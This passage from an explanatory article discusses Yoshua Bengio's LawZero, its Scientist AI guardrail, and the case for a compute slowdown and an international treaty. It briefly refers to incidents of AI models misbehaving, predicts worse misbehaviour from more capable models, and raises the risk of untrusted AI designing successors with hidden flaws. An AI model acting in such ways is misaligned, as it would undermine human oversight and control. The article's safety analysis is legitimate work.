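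Bengio stressed that words such as "seek" and "try" were shorthand for how the systems behave and implied nothing about consciousness. He presented his explanations as hypotheses. They fit the incidents, but some incidents could also have simpler explanations, such as a badly designed reward that a developer could correct. If his hypotheses are right, more capable models will misbehave more seriously unless developers change how they train them. That would strengthen the case for trying something like Scientist AI, but it would not show that Scientist AI works.

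In his October letter he wrote, "We need to slow down", and doubted that governments would pass adequate regulation in time. He also wrote that he had "never been more confident" that LawZero and similar groups were on a path to AI under human control, but said they lacked time and people. In November he told CBS News that the most urgent task was to stop the advance towards more capable systems. He suggested starting with computing power, because most of it goes into training new models rather than running existing ones.

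Bengio wants a group of countries to decide together what happens after that, rather than leaving it to the companies or any single government. He told 80,000 Hours that a treaty should commit those countries to develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. He also thinks society should choose a guardrail's threshold, since that is a decision about how much risk to accept.

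### Does the program need a slowdown?

LawZero can run its first experiments by fine-tuning an open model or training a small one, however fast companies such as OpenAI and Google advance. A guardrail for existing agents does not strictly require those companies to slow down either, though it would become less valuable as the agents improved. Bengio sees the guardrail partly as a way to gain time, because it would reduce some risks while LawZero developed the agentic version. But it could also leave LawZero with less time if it made companies feel safe enough to release more powerful agents sooner.

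The agentic version depends much more on timing. LawZero would have to complete its demonstration, find billions of dollars or a willing company, and train a model from scratch. Unless a leading company took up the method early, the result would probably arrive years after the agents it was meant to replace. Bengio is particularly worried that by then companies will have used untrusted AI systems to design newer ones, which could contain flaws that nobody can find. A slowdown would help most at this stage.

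He also expects LawZero's work to make regulation easier. Governments hesitate to regulate, he argues, because they fear that their own companies will fall behind. They would have less reason to fear this if LawZero could show that safe systems need not be less capable. A convincing demonstration would therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on, but LawZero needs the slowdown to finish its work. He favors pursuing both the demonstration and the slowdown, and accepts that neither may come in time.

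The two efforts can conflict. In October, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Some of them might join LawZero, which needs engineers with experience of large models. But they are also the employees most likely to argue for a trial of the guardrail, and LawZero would lose their support inside the companies if they left.

A limit on computing power would create another difficulty, because Scientist AI would eventually need its own frontier-scale training run. Regulators would have to either apply the limit to LawZero or exempt it. To justify an exemption, they would need evidence that the method stays safe at large scale, and most of that evidence could come only from that training run.
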